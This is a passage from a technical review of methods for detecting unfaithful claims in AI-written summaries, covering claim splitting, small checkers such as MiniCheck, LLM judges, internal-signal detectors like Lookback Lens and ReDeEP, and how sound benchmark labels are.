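Suppose a summary contains the sentence "drug X eased night-time symptoms in adults with mild asthma who took it for 12 weeks". A program might split this into three claims: "drug X eased night-time symptoms", "the patients were adults with mild asthma" and "they took the drug for 12 weeks". The first claim no longer has its qualifiers, so a strict checker might reject it even though the original sentence included them.

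Splitting can also hide an error. The sentence "Patients reported fewer night-time symptoms because their asthma was mild" contains an invented cause. If a program splits it into "patients reported fewer night-time symptoms" and "their asthma was mild", it drops the word "because" and checks only the two parts that the source supports.

As one remedy, *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to a basic statement of subject, relation and object. The program sometimes mistakenly attached a qualifier to another qualifier instead, more often when sentences were long and abstract. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead uses the parts of a claim to find evidence, then scores that evidence against the whole claim. A passage that supports one part may fail this test because a condition is missing.

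Splitting a sentence into claims sometimes adds claims that the sentence didn't make. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about the tennis player Àlex Corretja, the defending champion, not taking part in a tournament. The resulting claims also include who won the title and the name of a player in the final. These added claims raise the sentence's score if the source supports them and count as errors if it doesn't.

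Pronouns cause a further problem. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of relativity and Nobel Prize into two claims, the second of which begins with "He". A rule detects that this claim doesn't make sense on its own, and the program replaces "He" with Einstein's name. Other missing context is harder to restore. If an answer about the Middle East includes the sentence "John has called for peace", a checker may need to know where he wants peace. Claimify, a system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), adds such details in brackets to mark them as inferences, which are less reliable than the sentence's own words.

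*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a claim with several parts was left whole, the checker tended to accept it on partial evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims helped only when each part came with its own matching evidence. Giving the checker the same evidence for every part brought little benefit and sometimes made the results worse. How finely claims should be split also varies between checkers, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025).

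### Small checkers trained on constructed documents

*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model trained to check all the facts in a sentence together. In one example, a summary says that airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, an interviewee accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. To detect that the source supports only half of the claimed disagreement, a checker must combine remarks from different parts of the interview.

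MiniCheck constructs training examples that require this kind of reading by starting with claims written by people and building documents around them. The steps below use an invented claim, "more than 200 people took part in the trial, which lasted 12 weeks".

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, here the number of people and the length of the trial.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the number of people, these could be "the Oslo and Bergen clinics enrolled 150 people" and "the Trondheim clinic, the only other one, enrolled 62".
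3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences, such as the one about Trondheim. If a check confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this version becomes an unsupported example.
5. The program pairs both documents with smaller claims made from one or more of the facts. The version without Trondheim still supports the claim about 12 weeks.

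A second method began with real documents. GPT-4 summarised each third of a document in one sentence. The program then deleted source sentences one at a time and checked which facts in the summary still had support. It also paired each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which might support it indirectly.

Together the methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. FactCC's unsupported examples came mostly from altering a true sentence, while MiniCheck's came from removing evidence. MiniCheck's examples are therefore closer to unsupported extrapolation, where a claim may sound reasonable but the source doesn't establish it.

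The largest of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters. It takes a document and a sentence and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, the model scores the sentence against each one and uses the highest score. Its overall accuracy was close to GPT-4's, and checking about 13,000 examples cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Splitting sentences into facts first brought no consistent improvement and multiplied the cost by two to four. But splitting can still help a person find the error, because MiniCheck doesn't output an explanation with its score.

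### LLM judges and their instructions

An LLM judge needs no special training. A program gives a general-purpose model the source, the claim and a set of written rules, or rubric, and asks for a label. The judges in *Averaging Bias* write 1 for a faithful sentence and 0 for an unfaithful one. To get a graded score, the program compares the probabilities of the two digits:

score = *P*(1) / (*P*(1) + *P*(0))

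Other judges give more detail. G-Eval has a GPT model write out reasoning steps before it gives a score. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used G-Eval in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They also had GPT-4o mark the exact words in a summary that were inconsistent with the source, and used its marks to train other models.

The verdict depends heavily on the rubric. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) includes two prompts with different standards. One tells GPT-4o to reject a summary if the evidence contradicts it or can't verify it. The other, for claims that require inference, says "Don't be pedantic" and aims mainly to stop contradictions and completely unfounded statements. "Drug X relieves asthma" should fail under the first prompt but might pass under the second, because the trial gives it some support.

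### Seven sentences, three detectors

The table compares three detectors on the asthma sentences. The first accepts a sentence if at least half of its words occur in the source. The second is SummaC's grid. The third is an LLM judge with this rubric: "Accept a claim only if the source alone supports every part of it, including its scope and certainty. Allow paraphrase and arithmetic, but not outside knowledge."

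The word-overlap results follow from the percentages given earlier for these sentences. The other results are expectations, not measurements.

| Sentence | Correct verdict under the rubric | Word overlap | Entailment grid (expected) | LLM judge (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those given drug X reported fewer night-time symptoms than those given a placebo. | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
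| Participants who received drug X described fewer symptoms at night than participants who received a dummy treatment. | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Accept | Accept |
| More than 200 people took part. | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Uncertain | Accept |
| The trial took place in Scandinavia. | Reject | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Uncertain |
| Drug X relieves asthma. | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
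| Drug X reduced night-time symptoms by calming inflammation in the airways. | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Drug X improved lung function. | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject | Reject |

Word overlap gets four of the seven wrong, and no other cut-off would sort them all correctly.

The entailment grid should identify the paraphrase and the contradiction. It will probably do worse on the generalisation, which closely resembles the first sentence of the source. Entailment training sets contain many everyday descriptions, such as image captions, which provide little training in judging whether a result applies beyond the people studied.

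The LLM judge should do best, but its stored knowledge can interfere. It may accept "Scandinavia" despite the rubric, since Qi and colleagues found that judges were weakest on additions that were true. If drug X were a well-known asthma treatment, the judge might also accept "drug X relieves asthma" from memory.

None of the three would notice if a summary contained only the quotation and left out the result for lung function.

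### Claims that combine several passages

HalluTree, the system that Oomen and colleagues built, treats claims that need inference separately. GPT-4o first divides a summary into sentence-like claims and replaces pronouns with names. It then sorts them into three groups:

- **Extractive** claims have direct evidence for or against them in the source. Two small detectors check these, MiniCheck and a program called LettuceDetect, and a claim fails only if both reject it.
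- **Inferential** claims require reasoning. The model lists relevant facts from the source, adds elementary background knowledge if necessary, and writes numbered steps from those facts to a verdict. It then checks the steps one by one.
- **Unverifiable** claims, such as opinions and advice, receive no further check.

The result is a tree with the summary at the top, its claims below, and the evidence for each claim at the bottom. The summary passes only if every claim the system checked passes.

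In one example, the claim is that SriLankan Airlines operates only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air taxi service. The steps show that the source confirms the end of the air taxi service but has no information about the rest of the fleet, so the claim fails. A reader who disagrees can see which step to challenge. Treating every claim as extractive clearly lowered accuracy, while treating every claim as inferential lowered it less.

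The sorting also creates risks. HalluTree would probably accept "the trial took place in Scandinavia", because the location of Norway counts as background knowledge, which a permissive standard allows. More seriously, it might set aside a sentence such as "doctors should offer drug X to people with asthma" as advice. Peters and Chin-Yee counted such recommendations as generalised conclusions, so HalluTree could skip one of the errors that matter most in medical summaries. It also needs many calls to a language model, and an early mistake in splitting or sorting affects every later step.

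### From sentence scores to a verdict

Any detector that checks a summary in parts needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The minimum is 0.20, while the mean is

(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.68

With a pass mark of 0.5, the summary fails under the first rule and passes under the second, although the detector's scores are the same.

The minimum sentence score matches the definition of faithfulness, since one unsupported claim makes a summary unfaithful. With the mean, one unsupported sentence has less effect on the score as the summary gets longer. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, the mean is still 0.88.

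But the minimum is very sensitive to the detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of perfectly faithful ten-sentence summaries and 79% of thirty-sentence ones.

This may be why Laban and colleagues got better results from the mean. SummaC's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 72.1% when they averaged the best scores for each summary sentence, compared with 68.8% when they took the minimum. Another possible reason is the leniency of human labels described in *Averaging Bias*. If the people who labelled the test summaries were lenient in this way, the mean would agree better with their labels without being better at finding unfaithful summaries.

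For someone correcting a summary, a list of the sentences that failed is more useful than either number. The combined score matters mainly when software has to accept or reject whole summaries.

### Checking a summary while the model writes it

All these detectors can run after a sentence is complete. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained one to check unfinished text, so that it can steer a model away from an error before the model writes it. An unfinished sentence may not make a claim yet, so they count a *prefix*, the text written so far, as supported if some sensible ending would produce a text that the source supports.

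Researchers created training examples from summaries in which GPT-4 had located the first unsupported words. Any prefix of a summary that stopped before those words counted as supported, and any prefix that included all of them as unsupported. They used these examples to train a model with 1 billion parameters.

As another model writes a summary, the detector examines each likely next token. Let ℓ be the writing model's raw score for a token and *p* the detector's estimate that the source supports the text with that token added. If *p* is below 0.5, the program changes the score to

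ℓ + λ · log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When *p* is below 0.5, the logarithm is negative and acts as a penalty, and λ sets its strength. If λ is 1 and *p* is 0.1, the token becomes nine times less likely relative to tokens without a penalty. In one example, the penalty changed the writing model's name for a former goalkeeper from "Jeremy" to "Nicky", the name in the source.

Harary and colleagues tested this method on news articles from XSum. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the share of summary sentences accepted by a larger version of MiniCheck from 76.2% to 82.4%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the method scored 81.5%. GPT-4.1 also rated the smaller model's summaries higher with the method than without it, but rated the larger model's slightly higher still. Generating summaries took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long with the method, depending on the model. An earlier approach,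 which completed a draft summary for every candidate token before checking it, was about 26 times slower than this one.

Missing qualifiers are difficult for a prefix detector to catch. "Drug X eased night-time symptoms" is acceptable as a prefix, because the sentence could continue with "in adults with mild asthma over 12 weeks". The claim is too broad only if the model ends the sentence there, so the detector has to penalise the full stop rather than a word. The method also needs the writing model's scores for its possible next tokens. People who run an open model can read and change these scores, but many commercial services don't provide enough access.

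## Can a model's internal signals show that it has left the source?

Some detectors only compare the summary with its source, so their results don't depend on which model wrote the summary. Others take measurements from that model, such as how much it attended to the source or how confident it was in each word. Most of these assume that a model draws less on its source when it adds something unsupported. This is often true, but a model can also draw heavily on a passage and overstate it.

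### Attention to the source and to the summary so far

As a model writes, each attention head divides its attention between the source and the words already written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the two. If the source has *N* tokens and the model has written *m* tokens so far, they calculate two averages for each head:

*A*(source) = (total attention to the source) / *N*

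*A*(new) = (total attention to the model's own text) / *m*

lookback ratio = *A*(source) / (*A*(source) + *A*(new))

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 300-token source and 40% to the 20 tokens written so far. The average attention per token is 0.002 for the source and 0.02 for the summary, so the ratio of the source's average to the sum of the two is 0.09. If the head still divides its attention this way when the summary reaches 200 tokens, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio can therefore rise without the source getting a larger share of the attention.

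Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so every token it writes has 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text, and a simple classifier combines the averages using weights learned from labelled examples. To create these examples, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts of the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. About half of the summaries contained an error.

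AUROC measures a detector's performance as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faithful passage above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After training on question answering, the detector scored 0.853 on summaries that had already been divided into faithful and unfaithful passages. Those divisions aren't available for a new summary, and when the text was cut into eight-token pieces instead, the score fell to 0.661. An entailment classifier from Vectara scored 0.766 and 0.571 on the same two tests, though eight tokens rarely contain a whole claim for it to assess.

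In the detector's learned weights, a higher ratio of attention to the source predicts faithfulness for some heads and unfaithfulness for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second kind of head keeps a text consistent with itself. The detector worked best when it used both kinds. It needs the attention weights of every head, so in practice it requires an open model.

### Separate scores for the source and for stored knowledge

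When an attention head puts little weight on the source, the model may be using stored knowledge or finishing a phrase. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure the model's use of the source and of stored knowledge separately.

Their *external context score* starts with the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most. The program averages the final-layer vectors of those tokens to get *e*, then compares the result with *x*, the final-layer vector at the point where the model is writing:

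*E* = (*e* · *x*) / (|*e*| |*x*|)

The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the model is writing something close in meaning to what the head attended to.

The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. The program turns the vectors before and after the block into two sets of next-token probabilities, *q*, and calculates the distance between them:

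*P* = JSD(*q*(before), *q*(after))

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the block changes nothing. The detector then combines the scores from the heads and blocks most closely linked to hallucination:

hallucination score = α Σ*P* − β Σ*E*

Here α and β are positive weights. The score rises when feed-forward blocks change the prediction a lot and when the output has little in common with the passages the heads attended to. A second version compares longer chunks of text instead of single tokens.

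On RAGTruth, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average external context scores for faithful responses than for hallucinated ones.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are indirect. A feed-forward block may change a prediction in a way that fixes the grammar without supplying any fact. The external context score is another measure of resemblance to the source, which is a poor guide to whether the source supports a claim. The method needs even more access to the model than the lookback ratio does, because it uses the model's internal vectors as well as its attention weights.

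### How confident is the model in each claim?

A model's confidence is easier to obtain, because some commercial services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. But a low probability may mean only that the model could have used a synonym or moved on to a different subject. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) presents *claim-conditioned probability*, a measure designed to ignore both possibilities.

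For each word, the program collects up to ten alternatives that the model might have written. An entailment classifier compares the text containing each alternative with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as having the same meaning, and one that contradicts it counts as a rival answer. The program discards the rest, since they would have led to a different kind of claim. The score for a word is

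CCP(word) = *P*(same meaning) / [*P*(same meaning) + *P*(rival answers)]

Suppose a model writes "the trial took place in Norway". At the last word, it gave "Norway" a probability of 0.50, "Norwegian" 0.10, "Sweden" 0.15 and "three" 0.25. "Norwegian" would have led to much the same claim, "Sweden" is a rival, and "three" might have begun "three clinics". The score is therefore 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, well above the raw probability of 0.50. The uncertainty of a whole claim is

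1 − the product of CCP(word) over its words

with words such as "the" and "in" counted as certain.

The calculation added only 3% to 8% to the time Mistral 7B took to write its text and score the claims, excluding the time spent splitting the text into claims. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 review, describes methods based on token probabilities as the usual baselines for newer methods.

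Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies that models wrote without a source. Against automatic labels, its AUROC for English text ranged from 0.58 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.71 for Jais 13B. These figures measure how well a model's confidence predicts whether a claim is true, not whether a document supports it. In a summary, the source also affects the model's probabilities, but the score can't separate that influence from the influence of stored knowledge. A model trained on many sentences like "drug X relieves asthma" may write one with high confidence even when the source doesn't support it.

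### Removing parts of the source

A more direct way to find out whether a model used a sentence is to delete the sentence and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this as follows:

1. Split the source into sentences.
2. Make at least 32 shortened versions, each with a random selection of sentences removed.
3. For each version, calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement.
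4. Fit a formula that predicts *p* from which sentences remain.

The formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* remains and 0 if it is missing. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This makes 32 versions enough even for a source of 98 sentences.

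To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in log probability:

drop = log *P*(statement | full source) − log *P*(statement | shortened source)

If the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its natural logarithm drops by about 1.4. The method found influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives tested. Average attention did nearly as well in Llama-3-8B but much worse in Phi-3-mini, so attention isn't always a reliable guide even to which passages a model used.

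Removal requires only the ability to edit the prompt and read the probability of a fixed piece of text. It doesn't require access to attention weights or internal vectors, but it takes dozens of extra runs for each response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sentences that *cause* a statement from those that *support* it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence gets a high score even though it doesn't support the result. This helps a person find the mistake, but the score alone doesn't show that there is one. They therefore added a step in which Llama-3-8B received only the most influential sentences and judged whether its own answer was correct, which it did better than when it had the whole text. This approach still needs an LLM judge to assess the evidence found by removing sentences.

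### Attention in translation and in summaries

Translation offers a clearer test of whether attention reveals unfaithful text, because a badly hallucinated translation may have nothing to do with the original. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tested the same signal on translations and summaries. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least work, like levelling a pile of earth. Here the earth is a model's attention, spread over the positions in the source. Their main measure is

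*c* = *W*₁(π, *u*)

where π is the attention at one step, averaged over the heads in a layer, and *u* is a perfectly even spread. *W*₁ is the amount of attention that has to move multiplied by the distance it moves. It is zero for even attention and largest when all the attention falls at one end of the source. The detector averages *c* over the layers and the words of the output, and needs no labelled examples except to choose a cut-off.

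On 3,414 translations from German to English, this measure had an AUROC of 0.937 for translations completely detached from the original. In hallucinated translations generally, attention tended to settle on a few positions from the first word and move little afterwards. A related measure of whether the same position kept receiving the most attention reached 0.957 for the completely detached ones. But the main measure scored only 0.629 for translations that were partly detached and 0.568 for repetitive ones. (The paper's background section describes evenly spread attention as the warning sign, but its results show the opposite.)

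The signal was much weaker for summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested the detector using T5-base, a small older model, on 1,116 news summaries from the AggreFact collection.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, CNN/*Daily Mail* | Balanced accuracy, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Even 57% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same summaries they tested it on. When they trained a classifier on the attention measures from CNN/*Daily Mail* and applied it to XSum, it did worse than guessing, at 44.2%.

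Their explanation distinguishes *retrieval failure*, where a model attends to the wrong part of the source, from *content misuse*, where it attends to the right part but misrepresents it. Hallucinated translations mostly involve retrieval failure, but unfaithful summaries more often involve content misuse, which this measure can't detect.

That is plausible, but Onyshchuk and colleagues didn't test it directly, since they didn't check which passages received attention in individual unfaithful summaries. Averaging the heads may also have hidden the few retrieval heads that do most of the copying. The summaries came from an existing collection, so T5-base probably hadn't written most of them, and its attention may have differed from that of the models that wrote them.

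### The right passage and the wrong claim

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They took responses in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated and found the passage that the model attended to most while writing the unsupported words. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage revealed the conflict between the response and the source. The result comes from one small model and an automatic judge, but it suggests that most of these errors happened after the model had found the relevant text. Chen and colleagues' experiments with altered evidence support this conclusion, since the models had encoded evidence that they didn't always follow.

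The asthma trial shows why this limits detectors. A model writing "drug X relieves asthma" would probably attend to the sentence about night-time symptoms, just as it would when writing a correct paraphrase. The claim is too broad only because it omits qualifiers, and omitted qualifiers have no tokens, so attention to the source doesn't obviously lapse anywhere in the text. The correct paraphrase could even look more suspicious to a detector, because replacing "placebo" with "dummy treatment" draws on stored knowledge of the language.

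The opposite problem arises when the source supports a claim that the model also learned in training. Suppose a leaflet says that infants should sleep on their backs, and a model's summary repeats this. The claim is faithful, but the model might have reproduced it from training rather than from the leaflet. The table gives predicted, not measured, results for three kinds of signal.

| Claim | Supported? | Attention to the source | Model's confidence | Effect of removing the relevant sentence |
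|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the asthma result | Yes | High | Moderate or high | Large |
| "Drug X relieves asthma" | No | High | Moderate or high | Large |
| "Infants should sleep on their backs" | Yes | High or low | High | Small |

None of the three signals separates the supported claims from the unsupported one. Removal might still help a reader check the asthma claim, because deleting "lung function did not change" could make the claim *more* probable. The deleted sentence would then get a negative score, which would point the reader to the evidence against the claim.

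The external context score may also fail to distinguish answers the model read in the source from those it remembered. Sun and colleagues selected faithful responses to questions that Llama-2-7B could also answer correctly without the documents. These responses had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than hallucinated ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better use of the source. But a remembered answer that agrees with the source would also resemble it. The summary is equally faithful in either case, but whether the model read or remembered the answer affects how far a reader can trust its next summary.

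### Larger models and other models' text

Newer studies have improved these detectors and tested them on somewhat larger models. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on part of RAGTruth and reports an AUROC of 0.73 for the original type of lookback classifier and 0.838 for one that processes the lookback ratios in sequence. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) presents DarkLens, which detects reliance on the source. It beat ReDeEP on XSum summaries from all six models tested, which had 4 to 13 billion parameters. These models are still small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the results may not carry over.

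In the Qwen3-14B test, the model was a *proxy*, meaning it processed text written by other models. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) takes the same approach with seven models and reports better results than ReDeEP's. With a proxy, researchers can check text from a commercial model whose internals they can't access. But the proxy's signals only show how it processes the finished text, so they can't show whether the model that wrote the text used the source.

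Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured how this substitution affects detection in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. With Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.798 for the model's own responses and 0.727 for responses from all six models in the collection. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC fell only from 0.747 to 0.737.

ReDeEP's AUROC fell to about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, a new collection of answers, none written by Llama models, based on sources of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.77. Part of ReDeEP's drop came from the 14% to 22% of responses that didn't fit in the memory of a 95-gigabyte graphics processor and were given a neutral score of 0.5. ReDeEP stores the attention between every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the memory needed.

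## How accurate are the detectors, and how sound are the labels that test them?

If 90% of the sentences in a set of summaries are faithful, a detector that accepts everything gets 90% of its verdicts right without finding a single error. Researchers therefore often report *balanced accuracy*, which gives faithful and unfaithful text equal weight. It combines the *detection rate* *d*, the share of unsupported claims that a detector flags, with the *false alarm rate* *f*, the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags:

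balanced accuracy = [*d* + (1 − *f*)] / 2

A detector scores 50% if it accepts everything, flags everything or guesses at random. Detectors with the same score can behave very differently. One that catches 60% of errors and flags no good sentences scores 80%, and so does one that catches 90% of errors but flags 30% of good sentences.

### FaithBench and its difficult summaries

Detectors do especially badly on FaithBench. The best one Bao and colleagues tested was RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and, in this test, used GPT-4o to check them. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt, three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50% and 55%, and Vectara's open HHEM detector scored 52%.

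These scores are weak evidence of how accurate detectors are on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. They ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. This limits how accurate the five can be as a group. If three of them reject a summary and two accept it, either 60% or 40% of them are right. The selection lowers other detectors' accuracy only if they tend to make the same mistakes as these five.

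*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives balanced accuracies for the same detectors on FaithBench and three other collections, including AggreFact, which contains summaries by older models, and TofuEval, which contains summaries of meetings.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
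| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |

GPT-4o, HHEM, o3-mini and MiniCheck all did much worse on FaithBench, although only the first two of these were used to help select its passages. FaithBench therefore contains errors that are hard for detectors in general, but it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

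Scores also depend on how borderline cases are treated. Bao and colleagues counted "questionable" summaries as unfaithful and "benign" ones as faithful, whereas the later comparison left both out. That probably explains much of GPT-4o's rise from 56.2% to 62.5% with nearly the same prompt. Both tests also used prompts from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark. GPT-4o and o3-mini did worse with these than with the simple prompt in the first test, but better in the second.

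Adding examples to the prompt helped far more than rewording it. Without examples, o3-mini's best score was 68.8%. The model scored 84.0% when its prompt included nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people had marked in them. This helps a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but someone checking a summary of a new document has no such examples.

### Detection and false alarms on VeriGray

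Ding and colleagues tested detectors on single sentences from the VeriGray dataset. Their main comparison leaves out sentences that are ambiguous or depend on outside knowledge. The table gives some of the results, with false alarm rates calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags that were correct |
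|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 4.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 6.0% | 69.8% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 0.5% | 90.1% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 58.9% | 48.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% |
| ReDeEP | 57.1% | 66.7% | 52.5% | 20.1% |

ReDeEP's detection rate was close to GPT-5's, but it also flagged more than half of the faithful sentences, and four out of five of its flags were false alarms. MiniCheck had few false alarms but missed three-quarters of the errors. DeepSeek-V3 missed even more, although its flags were nearly always right. ReDeEP and claim-conditioned probability were at a disadvantage because they had to use a proxy for summaries written by commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

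GPT-5's lead may be slightly inflated because it was one of the five LLM judges whose disagreements prompted the annotators to recheck their labels. They could therefore correct labels that GPT-5 disputed, but not labels that only MiniCheck disputed. The annotators made the final decisions, and this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. Even so, GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences.

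GPT-5's most confident verdicts were more reliable. The judges in this test chose among VeriGray's detailed labels, of which "explicitly supported" indicates the most confidence. At its strictest setting, GPT-5 with web pages accepted more than 60% of the sentences, and under 4% of those it accepted were unfaithful. A publisher could use a detector this way to decide which sentences people should check first.

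### Why true additions pass

The web pages raised GPT-5's score by only 1.1 points, partly because the main comparison excluded the sentences that needed them most. When Ding and colleagues tested the LLM judges on all the labels, every judge misclassified most of the sentences that depended on outside knowledge, usually as faithful.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the judges don't detect when they are using their own knowledge. For example, a judge that learned about green jackets in training may miss that the golf article never explains them. Qi and colleagues found that their judges had the same difficulty with true additions, and that larger models weren't consistently better.

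When GPT-5 was given the web pages, its outside-knowledge labels were correct more often, but it still missed about as many sentences that needed that label. The annotators had collected these same pages as evidence, so an ordinary search might help less.

On FaithBench, o3-mini was similarly lenient, even when it could see annotated examples. It accepted 50 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled "benign", but only 74 of the 396 with unwanted errors. Most of those 50 verdicts are correct under a permissive standard, but a strict standard would count them all as mistakes.

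### Results with newer models

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared seven detectors on six existing collections. They report F1, which combines the detection rate *d* with precision *p*, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*)

F1 depends on how common errors are, so F1 scores can't be compared with balanced accuracy or across collections. On FaithBench sentences, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.493 and MiniCheck 0.378. On RAGTruth summaries, MiniCheck scored higher, with 0.730 to GPT-5-mini's 0.569. A detector trained on RAGTruth's training data scored 0.845 on RAGTruth but only 0.349 on FaithBench. A high score on one collection may therefore mean mainly that the detector has learned patterns specific to that collection.

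Kochelka and colleagues tested newer judges on sentences that models had written from lists of facts. On 108 held-out sentences, Claude Opus 5 gave the same 1-to-5 faithfulness score as the human annotators 70.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol matched them 69% to 71% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did. These are respectable results for a five-point scale, but the task is simpler than checking a summary of a long document.

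A newer judge can also agree less with human raters than an older one. *EJAI* (2026), a paper about an AI tool for discussing the environmental effects of data centres, compares two judges with human raters on 185 claims.

| Judge | Claims called unsupported | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% |
| Human raters | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) |

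The older model has the higher raw agreement, but this measure favours leniency when unsupported claims are rare. A program that accepted all 185 claims would have agreed with 90.5% of the human labels, more than either judge did. GPT-6 Astra may have raised false alarms or found errors that the raters missed, and the agreement figures can't show which.

### Errors in the labels

*Verifying the Verifiers* describes a way to find out whether the model or the label is wrong when they disagree. Four LLM judges checked the 1,749 items, and at least one judge disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. Other LLM judges then removed cases where the reasoning was incomplete or illogical, which left 344 for people to examine. Two annotators considered each case, taking about four minutes on average, and at first they agreed on only 52.4%. They eventually judged the model wrong in only 68 cases,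 and classed the rest as mislabelled or ambiguous. The most common kind of ambiguity was missing context, such as a claim that gives a person's full name when the document gives only part of it.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine detectors. MiniCheck 7B fell from second place to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models. Its score, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

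Some of that change may come from the cleaning method. People rechecked only the labels that at least one of the four LLMs had disputed, so any wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the data. The ambiguous items also came from this disputed group. On those items o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, while guessing would score about 50, so removing them was bound to help models that reason like the four LLMs. The paper also warns against applying its combined figure of 16% for mislabelled and ambiguous items to the original collections, because a filter had already removed unclear statements and near-copies of the source.

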